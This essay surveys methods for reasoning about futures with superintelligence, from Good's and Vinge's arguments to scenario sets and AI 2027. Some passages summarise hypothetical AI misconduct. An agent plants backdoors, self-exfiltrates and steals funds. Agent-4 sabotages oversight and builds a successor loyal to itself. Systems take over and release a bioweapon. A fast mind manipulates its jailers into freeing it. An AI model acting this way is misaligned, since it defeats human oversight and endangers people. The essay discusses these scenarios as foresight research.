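# Imagination and formal models as tools for reasoning about futures shaped by superintelligence

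## What can be known about a future with superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has observed a world that contains one, so people who want to prepare for such a world work with stories, expert guesses, games, probability estimates and mathematical models instead.

Superintelligence is a narrower idea than transformative AI, which means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Software that did most office work about as well as an ordinary employee, at a hundredth of the cost, would probably transform the economy without being superintelligent. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence, might last decades or weeks. A fast takeoff is called an intelligence explosion, which the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*,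 describes as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones.

Grba (2025) argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* that superintelligence and related concepts are vague, and that this vagueness lets in unfounded claims. The criticism is fair here, because the definition includes no unit for measuring "much better" and no list of tasks for "nearly every". Such a loose definition is good enough for thinking about what might happen, but betting on a date requires a more precise one, with a test for whether it has been met.

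### Forecasts, scenarios, models and speculation

One way to answer whether AI will take over AI research by the end of 2030 is to give a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen, stated with a probability or a distribution over dates or quantities. A forecaster might say there is a 25% chance, and eventually it will be clear whether AI did take over by then.

A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way events could unfold. *AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, is a well-known example. A scenario need not include a probability. Its author claims only that the events could follow one another without contradiction, so calling it unlikely does not refute it.

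A formal model is a set of explicit assumptions, written as equations, code or probabilities, from which an analyst computes conclusions. If research output doubles every time research effort quadruples, and effort grows tenfold a year, then output grows a little more than threefold a year (the square root of ten). This conclusion must be true if the assumptions are, but the assumptions may be wrong.

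Structured speculation means imagining something nobody has observed while following stated rules that limit what the writer may assume. The rules might allow minds that are as good as a strong human researcher's and a thousand times as fast, but forbid new physics or experiments that run faster than they do now. The writer then works out what a laboratory full of such minds would get done in a year. Like a scenario, the result is a possibility, but readers can see which convenient assumptions the writer could not make.

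Readers often mistake a scenario for a forecast, or quote a model's output without its assumptions. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) surveyed the available methods, from novels to expert panels and role-play, and judged that none of them reliably predicts the future of AI. He values them because they widen the range of futures people consider and give people a common language for arguing about which ones to aim for.

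### Conditional probability and calibration

A detailed story makes a poor forecast for an arithmetic reason. The conditional probability of an event is its probability given that some other event happens. If it snows on 20 of 100 winter mornings, and a commuter's train runs late on 15 of the snowy mornings and 8 of the others, the probability of a late train is 23%. The conditional probability of a late train given snow is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

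The probability of a chain of events is the product of the conditional probabilities of its steps. A story with ten steps, each 90% likely given the steps before it, has about a 35% chance of coming true. Muehlhauser (2012) declined to tell detailed stories about the future for this reason, and split the subject into separate claims. One is that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. Another is that if human-level AI arrives, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI follows through an intelligence explosion. Separating the claims helps to locate disagreements. Two people can agree on the conditional claim even if one thinks human-level AI is centuries away.

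Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she gives each of 50 events a 70% chance and about 35 happen, she is well calibrated at that level, but if only 25 happen, she is overconfident. Calibration can only be judged over many settled questions, because an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten.

A base rate is the frequency of an event in comparable past cases. An insurer can use one to price a policy for a driver she has never met, because she knows how often thousands of similar drivers have crashed. There is no base rate for the arrival of superintelligence, only loose analogies such as the industrial revolution or the evolution of humans. Each of those happened once, and they ran at very different speeds, so a forecaster's choice between them largely determines her forecast.

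Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also lack a track record, which a RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, counts among the field's main weaknesses. No forecast of AGI's arrival has come true, because it has not arrived. Only forecasts whose dates have passed can be judged, and this skews the record, because someone who predicted 1990 is known to be wrong while someone who predicts 2060 may be just as wrong without anyone knowing yet. Forecasters can practice on smaller, nearer-term questions about AI, but no one knows whether skill at those carries over to something this different.

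### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

We can reach conclusions about superintelligence without base rates. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) reasoned from a definition and one observation. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, and observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

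The step from Good's definition to better machines is sound, but the further step to an explosion needs more than he assumed. If each machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, capability grows about 117-fold over 50 generations. If improvements instead get harder to find, so that the gain halves each generation (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), capability never rises more than about 21% above where it began. Both cases satisfy all of Good's assumptions. They differ in how fast the returns to further design work shrink, which is an empirical question that a definition cannot settle. The argument also leaves out how long a generation takes, which matters if each new machine has to wait for a chip factory.

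Good also called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, in a passage quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993). Nobody did, but this counts only slightly against Good's sense of timing, since he claimed no more than better-than-even odds. The failed prediction doesn't weaken his argument, because the argument doesn't depend on a date.

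Good also acknowledged the limits of his foresight. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry, a guess that looks respectable now that neural networks dominate AI. But about the machines that ultraintelligent machines would design, he wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### Vinge's wall

Vinge developed that aside into a thesis at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He said that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The later date has not yet passed. He called the event the Singularity and described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought writers of technically careful science fiction had already encountered it, since their most diligent extrapolations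 now ended in the unknowable, at what he called "an opaque wall across the future".

His argument is based on speed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can test them against the world. Humans can imagine the results of different actions, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that could simulate those results even faster would, he argues, open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals.

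Vinge recognized, though, that speed alone does not put a wall between people and knowledge of the future. He separated weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a different kind. The weak kind is fairly easy to reason about. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers and argued that, within some years of the prisoner's own time, he would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thought takes the jailers about 32 seconds. To illustrate the strong kind, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at enormous speed and doubted that a thousand years of this would produce any human insight. The wall is real if a superintelligence is as far beyond people as people are beyond that dog.

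Five years later the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. They most often criticized the claim that the future after the singularity is unknowable. Hanson contended that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, perhaps slowly. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for people who might otherwise have thought hard about that future. Vinge admitted that he had no conclusive argument for unknowability. His intuition still favored it, but he fell back on a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He explained that he took the metaphor from the use of "singularity" for a place where a smooth, simple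 model fails and a more complicated description is needed, and that he had not meant that anything becomes infinite.

That is a large retreat, because we can respond to the failure of a simple model by building a better one, while a wall would give us reason to stop. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the same discussion, accepted the milder wording and said that the remaining dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that minds hard for us to envision may appear over the next billion years, but Vinge put the change within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson read him as claiming that progress speeds up with processor speed, and offered two facts against this. Progress accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers became vastly faster over the last century without much increase in the rate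 of progress. The second fact is weaker evidence than it looks, since those computers were not doing the research. Still, the objection shows that Vinge's claim about speed needed an argument beyond the evolutionary analogy, and he had not given one.

### What stays within reach

Some limits apply to any mind. The physicist Michael Nielsen gave examples of clearly stated goals that no intelligence could attain. Vinge accepted them but added that extreme successes remained possible. Light takes about three minutes to reach Mars at its closest, so unless physicists are badly wrong about relativity, no mind on Earth will get an answer from a machine there in under six minutes. Such limits are dependable, but they rule out very little of what a government would worry about.

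Incentives are easier to reason about. Vinge himself argued in the 1993 essay that every advance in automation confers such a competitive advantage that a law against it merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. This argument does not require understanding superior minds, because it concerns how companies and states behave before superintelligence exists. It may still be wrong. Much depends on whether rivals can monitor one another and on what each loses by waiting, and an analyst can state those conditions explicitly and vary them.

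The outcome of a superior mind's actions can sometimes be predicted even when the actions themselves cannot. A club player facing a top chess program cannot predict its moves, because if he could, he would play as well as the program does. But he can be nearly certain that he will lose and that every piece will move according to the rules. In Vinge's prisoner example, we can likewise predict the escape but not the route. The chess player can be confident, however, because he knows that the program plays to win. We don't know what goals a superintelligence would pursue, so even a rough prediction of its behavior depends on an assumption about them.

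The years before the threshold are the easiest to reason about, and Vinge's 1998 answers show one way to do so. Vinge pretended that it was 2050, that no machine had ever reached human level, and that he had to write an essay on why this had been obvious all along. His explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the best software can do grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. He did not claim that this was true, and he called it a bungle because he had given no way to measure how effective software is. Comparing this future with the Singularity still gave him a symptom to watch for. He would bet on the Counterpoint if people went on building large systems by deterministic software engineering, and on the Singularity if they turned to non-deterministic methods closer to biology.

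Imagination's part in that work was the pretend essay of 2050, without which there would have been no failure to explain and no symptom to look for. The formula, though crude, supplies magnitudes. If a tenfold gain in hardware lifts software from 1 to 2 on some scale, the next tenfold gain lifts it only to 3, and a millionfold gain over the starting point lifts it to 7. Models also make inconsistencies easier to notice. A novelist could write a future in which the Counterpoint holds, hardware improves a millionfold and software becomes a million times more effective, and many readers would not notice that the three cannot all be true until they did the sum.

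## Building a set of contrasting scenarios

Vinge found a symptom to watch for by comparing two futures, one with a Singularity and one without. Scenario planners similarly write several contrasting accounts of how events might unfold, then check how a plan would fare in each.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, used scenarios in the 1950s to think about nuclear war between superpowers, which, like superintelligence, nobody had observed. He and Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that focuses attention on causes and decision points (cited in *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026). Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, Shell's planners wrote scenarios that ranged from producer states restricting oil supply to no crisis at all. When the embargo came in October 1973, Shell's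 leadership had already worked through a similar disruption.

The Shell story made scenario planning famous, but it is weak evidence that the method works. Shell's scenarios included both a crisis and no crisis, so one of them would have looked like a correct prediction whatever happened. Shell may well have gained from the exercise, because managers who have already argued about what to do in an embargo can act sooner when one arrives, but nobody can test this by comparing Shell with an identical company that skipped it.

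### From a decision to a few stories

Suppose a mid-sized European country is deciding whether to build a national data center for AI. Its planners start from that decision, because it determines which facts about the future matter. They then list the drivers, the factors that could affect whether the center is a good idea: how fast AI improves, whether anyone can download the best models, whether the United States restricts chip exports, what electricity costs, and how many people will be of working age.

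Next the planners separate what is uncertain from what is nearly settled, which Wack called "predetermined elements". The working-age population of 2035 is mostly predetermined, because everyone who will be in it, except future migrants, is already part of the population. It is therefore roughly the same in every story. The speed of AI progress and the availability of the best models are far less certain and matter a great deal to a data center. If the planners give each of these two values (fast or slow, downloadable or closed), they get four futures.

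The planners discard any combination that contradicts itself and write a story for each of the others, explaining how the present could lead there. Then they test the plan against each story. If the best models are downloadable, the country can run them on its own machines and the center is valuable. If progress is fast and a few foreign companies keep the best models to themselves, the center can run only older models. The planners might then look for a version of the plan that does tolerably in all four futures, such as buying the land and the grid connection now and the chips later.

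Abdelwahed and colleagues list the usual standards for judging scenarios. Each scenario should be plausible, meaning only that it could happen. It should be internally consistent and relevant to the decision, and it should challenge what the organization expects. The scenarios should also differ from one another in structure. Three scenarios in which the same events happen at different speeds would fail that standard.

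### Two axes or many parameters

The most familiar form of scenario planning crosses two uncertain drivers to get four futures. People can remember four stories and discuss them in an afternoon. But everything outside the two axes has to follow from them or from the writer's taste. A planner who crosses speed with openness still has to decide whether the slow, open future includes an arms race, and the matrix doesn't help her choose.

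Morphological analysis avoids this by treating many drivers equally. The planners list the parameters, give each a few possible values, and consider every combination. The number of combinations grows very fast. In *On a Morphology of Contact Scenario Space* (2017), a study of how humanity might encounter extraterrestrial life, seven parameters with two to six values each give 1,728 combinations. Ten parameters with five values each give 9,765,625, which would take one person more than 18 years to consider at one a minute without stopping.

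Planners check pairs of values instead of whole futures. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each of those has 25 pairs of values, so planners make only 1,125 judgments. Ruling out one pair of values removes all 390,625 futures that contain it. If the planners rule out a fifth of the pairs, scattered at random, about 425 futures remain. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) applies this method to possible futures of human civilization, scoring each pair from 0 (not consistent) to 3 (highly consistent). A language model supplied arguments, but humans made the final assessment.

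Checking pairs does not catch every contradiction, so planners also have to check some triplets. For example, any two of the claims "America spends more on AI than China", "China spends more than Europe" and "Europe spends more than America" can be true together, but all three cannot. Even 425 futures are too many to write up, so planners group similar ones and write one story for each group. They have to judge how similar two futures must be to share a story.

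A computer can search more possible scenarios than a workshop can. Abdelwahed and colleagues note that a typical workshop produces only three to five narratives. They wrote a program that strings together permitted events and keeps one scenario for each distinct outcome. In one test they described six countries as they stood on January 1, 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible combinations of wars. With at most five events allowed, the program produced eight narratives with wars between five of the pairs, including all three wars that broke out among those countries by January 2026. But the researchers published in 2026, so knowing which wars had happened could have influenced the program's rules, even though the starting data were from 2021. The result would be more impressive if they had written the rules in 2021 too.

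### Five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used morphological analysis to build a set of AI scenarios for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. Norway had used the method in security planning, and the British government used it for its scenarios of AI in 2030. The Centre's researchers began with 25 parameters and kept nine that they judged important to policy and roughly independent. Each could be true or false. "Automated AI R&D", for example, was true if AI agents could speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. The other eight were economically useful agents, guardrails against misuse, a reliable method of alignment (making AI systems share their developers' goals), a narrow American lead over China, a clear front-runner among developers, powerful models that anyone can download, an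 escalating US–China race and a multilateral safety agreement.

The researchers left out the speed of takeoff. Their longer list included a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month, but they dropped it because they thought it mostly raised the chance of misalignment. Someone chiefly worried about superintelligence might have kept it, since the time available to respond affects almost every other policy.

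Nine true-or-false parameters give 512 combinations. The Centre describes four rules that together cut these to 210. Further discussion and grouping then reduced the 210 to about ten archetypes, so most of the selection was judgment, even though the procedure began with an exhaustive list.

The rules also involve more judgment than they seem to. One rule removes any future that combines a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no multilateral agreement. By the Centre's definitions, a front-runner is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a narrow American lead is less than a year. These two conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but not if it is Chinese, because an American developer that is behind is also less than a year ahead. Read literally, the rule excludes a future in which China leads by more than a year and no treaty exists, which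 a European government might want to consider.

Twenty experts then commented on drafts. The researchers had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but after hearing from the experts they added an ending with a long, tense standoff instead. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025) presents the five finished scenarios, each with two endings. The last column gives the Centre's assumption about how fast the computation used in the largest training run grows each year before that growth slows.

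| Scenario | Main development | The two endings | Initial yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Models run short of good training data and agents stay unreliable | Cheap, local AI spreads peacefully; or hackers exploit a powerful open model | 2.5× |
| Big AI | Three American companies dominate with agents that still need supervision | Digital workers transform the economy; or the companies use their position to block regulation | 3× |
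| Diplomacy | An AI agent's escape frightens governments into cooperating | A licensing treaty; or a distrustful pause | 3.25× |
| Arms Race | The US and China compete through state-backed efforts | War; or a lasting standoff | 3.25× |
| Takeoff | AI speeds up its own development until it reaches superintelligence | AI systems try to consolidate power; or many developers across the world have advanced AI | 3.5× |

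The stories are specific about causes. In Diplomacy, an AI agent called Nova inserts backdoors into its developer's systems while helping to improve their security. Months later, a user pushes Nova to make fast profits in cryptocurrency, and Nova uses a backdoor to copy itself to rented servers. The copies collect about $140,000 through scams and theft before the company and the US military shut them down. The sum is small, but the episode changes politics because people wonder what a more capable system would do. A government could use the story to ask who would detect such copies and who would have the authority to turn them off.

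### Which policies hold up

Better cyber defense helps in several of these otherwise very different futures. In Plateau's darker ending, ransomware overwhelms retailers, logistics networks and local governments. In its happier ending, cybercrime also rises, but large organizations have strong defenses. In Diplomacy, Nova exploits weak security. Even with the licensing treaty in place, a country outside it tries to steal a model.

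A ban on powerful open models does worse. An earlier ban might have prevented the wave of hacking in Plateau's darker ending, where governments pass one only after the model is already in circulation. But in Big AI, restrictions on open models help a few companies entrench themselves, and they later force the European Union to weaken its data protection rules by threatening to leave its market. A government would need to combine a ban with some protection against monopoly, or decide which danger is greater.

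The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* draws a similar conclusion. It recommends resilience in cybersecurity, economic structures, information and institutions, and warns that open models prevent concentrations of power but require strong defenses against misuse. Testing policies this way has a weakness, though, because the people who write a scenario also decide whether a policy works in it. The Centre's researchers say they left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse because they thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because they thought such futures unlikely. A reader who uses only these scenarios to weigh a ban on open models will therefore tend to overrate the ban.

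*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier scholar's warning that scenarios are "always selective and political". This is a good reason to publish the discarded combinations along with the finished stories, as the Centre partly did, but not to give up on scenarios.

### Sets built for other governments

In July 2025, RAND published eight scenarios for American policymakers, introduced in *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025). RAND asked how centralized or decentralized development of AGI might lead to good or bad outcomes for the United States. The Centre for Future Generations also presents its scenarios along two axes, but both of its axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development, are causes, while RAND's second axis is an outcome. Because RAND includes good and bad outcomes for both kinds of development,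 it is harder for a reader to conclude that centralization is simply good or bad. But "good for the United States" is a poor heading for a European or Chinese planner, who would sort the same futures differently.

CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a quicker exercise, held on a single day in spring 2025. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, brought together people from government, academia and business. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight office, led two of the breakout groups. A day is too short for hundreds of consistency checks, but it lets the officials who would have to respond to such scenarios argue with one another, which they can't do by reading a finished report.

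The sets are not independent. Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota of CIGI's team and a RAND researcher also advised the Centre for Future Generations. If all three sets include a US–China race, this is partly because some of the same people were involved.

### Do scenario exercises improve judgment?

Planners often recommend scenarios to counter tunnel vision (attending only to familiar futures) and anchoring (staying too close to one's first assumption). Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence that scenarios do this as mixed. On the favorable side, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in a 2013 experiment that scenario planning made management students less susceptible to framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. This result does not show that the students became better at foreseeing anything. Computing research rarely sets out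 to test whether scenarios make forecasts more accurate. Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 computing papers that used scenarios, and such testing was not among the five main purposes they found, which included learning what people need and anticipating risks.

Imagining scenarios in detail can lead people to assign them too much probability. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected political experts' forecasts for two decades, reported this effect in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked specialists and well-read outsiders about the futures of Canada, where Quebec might secede, and of Japan's economy. He then led them through exercises that divided broad possibilities into more specific scenarios and had them imagine how each could come about. The possibilities covered every case and excluded one another, so their probabilities should have summed to 1, but after the exercises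 they summed to more. The effect was strongest among "foxes", his name for experts who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than those devoted to one big theory. Foxes could see how almost any scenario might happen, so they assigned too much probability to too many of them.

Splitting a possibility into parts, which psychologists call unpacking, inflates probability estimates on much simpler subjects too. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people about causes of death in the United States. On average, people put the probability that a death was from natural causes at 58%. When the researchers asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average answers added up to 73%. Naming heart disease brings to mind deaths that "natural causes" does not. A vivid scenario does the same on a larger scale. Vividness also contributes to the conjunction fallacy,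 in which people judge a detailed story more likely than a simpler one that it contains.

Dividing all the probabilities by their total makes them sum to 1 again but does not remove the bias toward outcomes that are split into more scenarios. Suppose a planner thinks slow and fast AI progress are equally likely, at 50% each. She then splits fast progress into five scenarios and gives each 14%, for a total of 70%. Rescaling leaves slow progress at 42% and fast progress at 58%, although she has learned nothing new. She would do better to settle the broad probabilities first and then divide the 50% for fast progress among its five scenarios.

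Readers of a published set can easily make the same error. Two of the Centre's ten endings belong to Plateau, but that doesn't make a plateau 20% likely, because the researchers chose the number of endings to show a range of possibilities.

### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The Centre for Future Generations decided against assigning likelihoods to its scenarios because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and discuss what could lead to it. Abdelwahed and colleagues also avoid ranking futures, so that familiar ones get no advantage. This reasoning has some merit, because a minister who hears that a scenario has a 10% chance may stop listening, even if it would be a catastrophe.

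Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is, and Sarma and the other RAND reviewers want governments to prepare for AI futures in the same way, choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and poorly prepared for. They add that a forecast alone is often little help, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance still does not know whether her policy would change that chance. Convergence Analysis, a research group that also studies AI scenarios, likewise favors comparing strategies across many futures while experts disagree so widely about which one is coming.

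The defense comparison leaves out how planners choose their contingencies. Governments spend far more on preparing for a war over Taiwan than for one over Iceland, largely because they think a war over Taiwan is more likely. Money and attention are limited, so someone who prepares for one future and not another has usually made a judgment about probability. Leaving that judgment unstated makes it harder to challenge. Even the Centre made such a judgment. One of the main takeaways in *The future of AI* is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely".

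Probabilities matter less when one policy is at least as good as its rivals in every scenario. Such policies are rare because nearly every policy costs money that would be wasted in some futures. But planners can often work with a threshold instead of an exact probability. If a $1 billion program to protect hospitals and power grids would prevent $10 billion of damage in a world of large-scale automated hacking, and nothing otherwise, it pays for itself on average when that world is more than 10% likely. Officials who put the chance at 20% and 60% can both support the program, while one who puts it at 4% would have to defend the view that it is below 10%.

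The probability in this calculation is for the whole class of futures with large-scale automated attacks on public services. In the Centre's story, a research collective breaks a particular model's safeguards by December 2027. A story that specific will almost certainly not come true as written, but such attacks could happen in thousands of other ways, and the program would be useful in most of them.

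## Writing one future in detail

Some forecasters prefer to write one future at much greater length than the few pages a planner usually gives each of five scenarios. They include dates, budgets and the number of chips each country owns. They start from the present, write the next few months or year, and check it against current trends and what each company or government in the story would want to do. They then treat that period as history and write the next one. When the story stops being plausible, they go back and rewrite it.

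Daniel Kokotajlo, then at a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk, used this method in *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021). He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that all of it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year to 2026. He worked forwards because real events don't happen for the sake of an ending, whereas most authors begin with an ending and arrange the events to reach it. He told the writer Jasmine Sun that the story took him roughly two months of half-time work.

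In his version of 2022, chatbots are fun to talk to but erratic. In 2023, companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars training their largest models, and investors put money into applications that mostly don't work yet. Enthusiasm fades in 2024, while the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. In 2025, AI systems match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate with and betray one another. Engineers then use the same techniques to build assistants that do useful work by 2026. By then, AI-driven propaganda and censorship have divided the internet into territories dominated by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Much of the technical part came true, though Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the predicted rise in propaganda had not happened.

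Writing in such detail made Kokotajlo notice how little he knew. Several times a development seemed implausible to him, but he kept it because he could think of nothing more plausible. The detail also made his claims easier for others to correct than a vague prediction that AI would affect the media. For example, he had written that most Americans got their news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit, and the AI researcher Katja Grace pointed out that many people over 40 still relied on television, radio and newspapers.

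The story's timeline was also faster than his own forecast. His median date for advanced AI was then about 2029, but AI systems take over in his unfinished chapter on 2027. He published only the years up to 2026, partly because he found the takeover hard to write about. He later worried that readers who expected advanced AI to take more than twenty years had found the story reasonable without noticing where it was heading. Anyone who finds his 2026 realistic but expects superintelligence only in the 2040s ought to be able to explain what happens in the years between.

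### The making and plot of AI 2027

Kokotajlo went on to work at OpenAI, and after leaving he set up the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. Its first major release was *AI 2027*, in April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

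The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In early 2026, its researchers improve their algorithms 50% faster than they would without AI. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) of OpenBrain's best model, which narrows the company's lead. A month later, OpenBrain automates coding. Progress accelerates, and the company has a superintelligence in December.

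| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date if OpenBrain keeps racing | AI R&D uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task the best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | 4× |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the mental work of AI research | August 2027 | 25× |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 250× |
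| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000× |

In September, researchers at OpenBrain find signs that Agent-4, their newest model, is sabotaging work that could expose its real goals. An employee leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of executives and government officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

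The story splits here. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps going, and Agent-4 designs a successor that shares Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. The US government deploys these systems throughout the military and the civil service, and the systems build a robot economy. In 2030, when they no longer need people, they release a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to models whose written reasoning people can read, and outside researchers help align them. The AI Futures Project describes the result as a superintelligence aligned to a small group of company leaders and officials, who happen to use their power in ways largely good for the world. China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker, and it agrees to cooperate in exchange for resources in deep space.

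The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them. The second ending was harder to write. On episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland said they had tried to write a slowdown that would end well even if two or three months were too short to solve alignment, but they couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. The hopeful ending they published therefore depends on luck. They don't recommend it either, since they disagree with many of the choices people make in both endings.

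### What the year 2027 meant

The team published five supporting forecasts with the story, covering computing power, timelines, takeoff, the goals AI systems might have, and security. Lifland said the team finished much of the work on computing power early and put the numbers straight into the story. To decide what Agent-4 wants, they listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely, though he recalled giving it only a 10% or 20% chance. They wrote the timelines and takeoff forecasts later, he said, mostly to explain their reasoning, because moving the events by a year or halving the speed of takeoff would have meant a lot of rewriting.

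A formal model is much easier to update than a detailed story. An analyst can change one number and rerun the model, but a novelist who delays an invention by two years may have to change who is president when it arrives. When the team began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median date for superhuman AI. By publication his median had moved later, but the story kept its original date.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged this in the first note to the story, where they called the date "something like our mode" and said their medians were somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and 2030 8%, and spreads the other 47% over later years. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2030. She can call 2027 the most likely year and still think there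 is an 80% chance that the event will happen later. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction, and in November 2025 the authors added an explanation to the front page.

A copy of the 2021 story is titled *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. The story is one path among an enormous number, and it can't be a median because whole histories can't be ranked from lowest to highest. Dates can be ranked, so a date in the story can be a median, or it can be a mode.

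The authors also trust the earlier part of that path more than the later part. They based 2025 and 2026 mainly on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so small errors in the forecast compound. In the story, it takes about a year to get from AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to AI that outperforms everyone at everything. They thought this could plausibly go five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

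### The conjunction fallacy

The main objection to this kind of writing is that each added detail makes a story less likely but can make it more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, an outspoken woman who cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

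Professional forecasters make the same mistake. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The invasion supplies a reason for the suspension, which makes the suspension easier to imagine. But the first group's question covered a suspension for any reason, including an invasion of Poland, so its estimate should have been at least as high.

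Thinking in counts reduces the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked other students how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% gave the second group the higher figure. A reader of *AI 2027* can do the same by imagining 100 ways that history could continue from April 2025, then estimating in how many China steals a leading American model, and in how many of those the theft happens in February 2027.

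The probabilities of independent details in a story multiply, so twelve details that are each 80% likely have only about a 7% chance of all being right. *AI 2027* contains hundreds of details, many of them much less than 80% likely.

But details in a good story are rarely independent. If China steals a model, the race is more likely to tighten, and a tighter race makes a company more likely to ignore a warning. If the twelve details fall into three groups, and each group is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance that all twelve are right rises to 51%. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of all twelve details therefore overstates the objection to the main plot. The exact figure hardly matters for the story as written, because nobody expects it to be right about details such as which newspaper a whistleblower goes to, or in which month.

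### A story to argue with

*AI 2027* concedes that its task is impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go. It defends the attempt on the grounds that a detailed story gives people something specific to argue with. Someone who disagrees can point to the month where the story first goes wrong. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's minds about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

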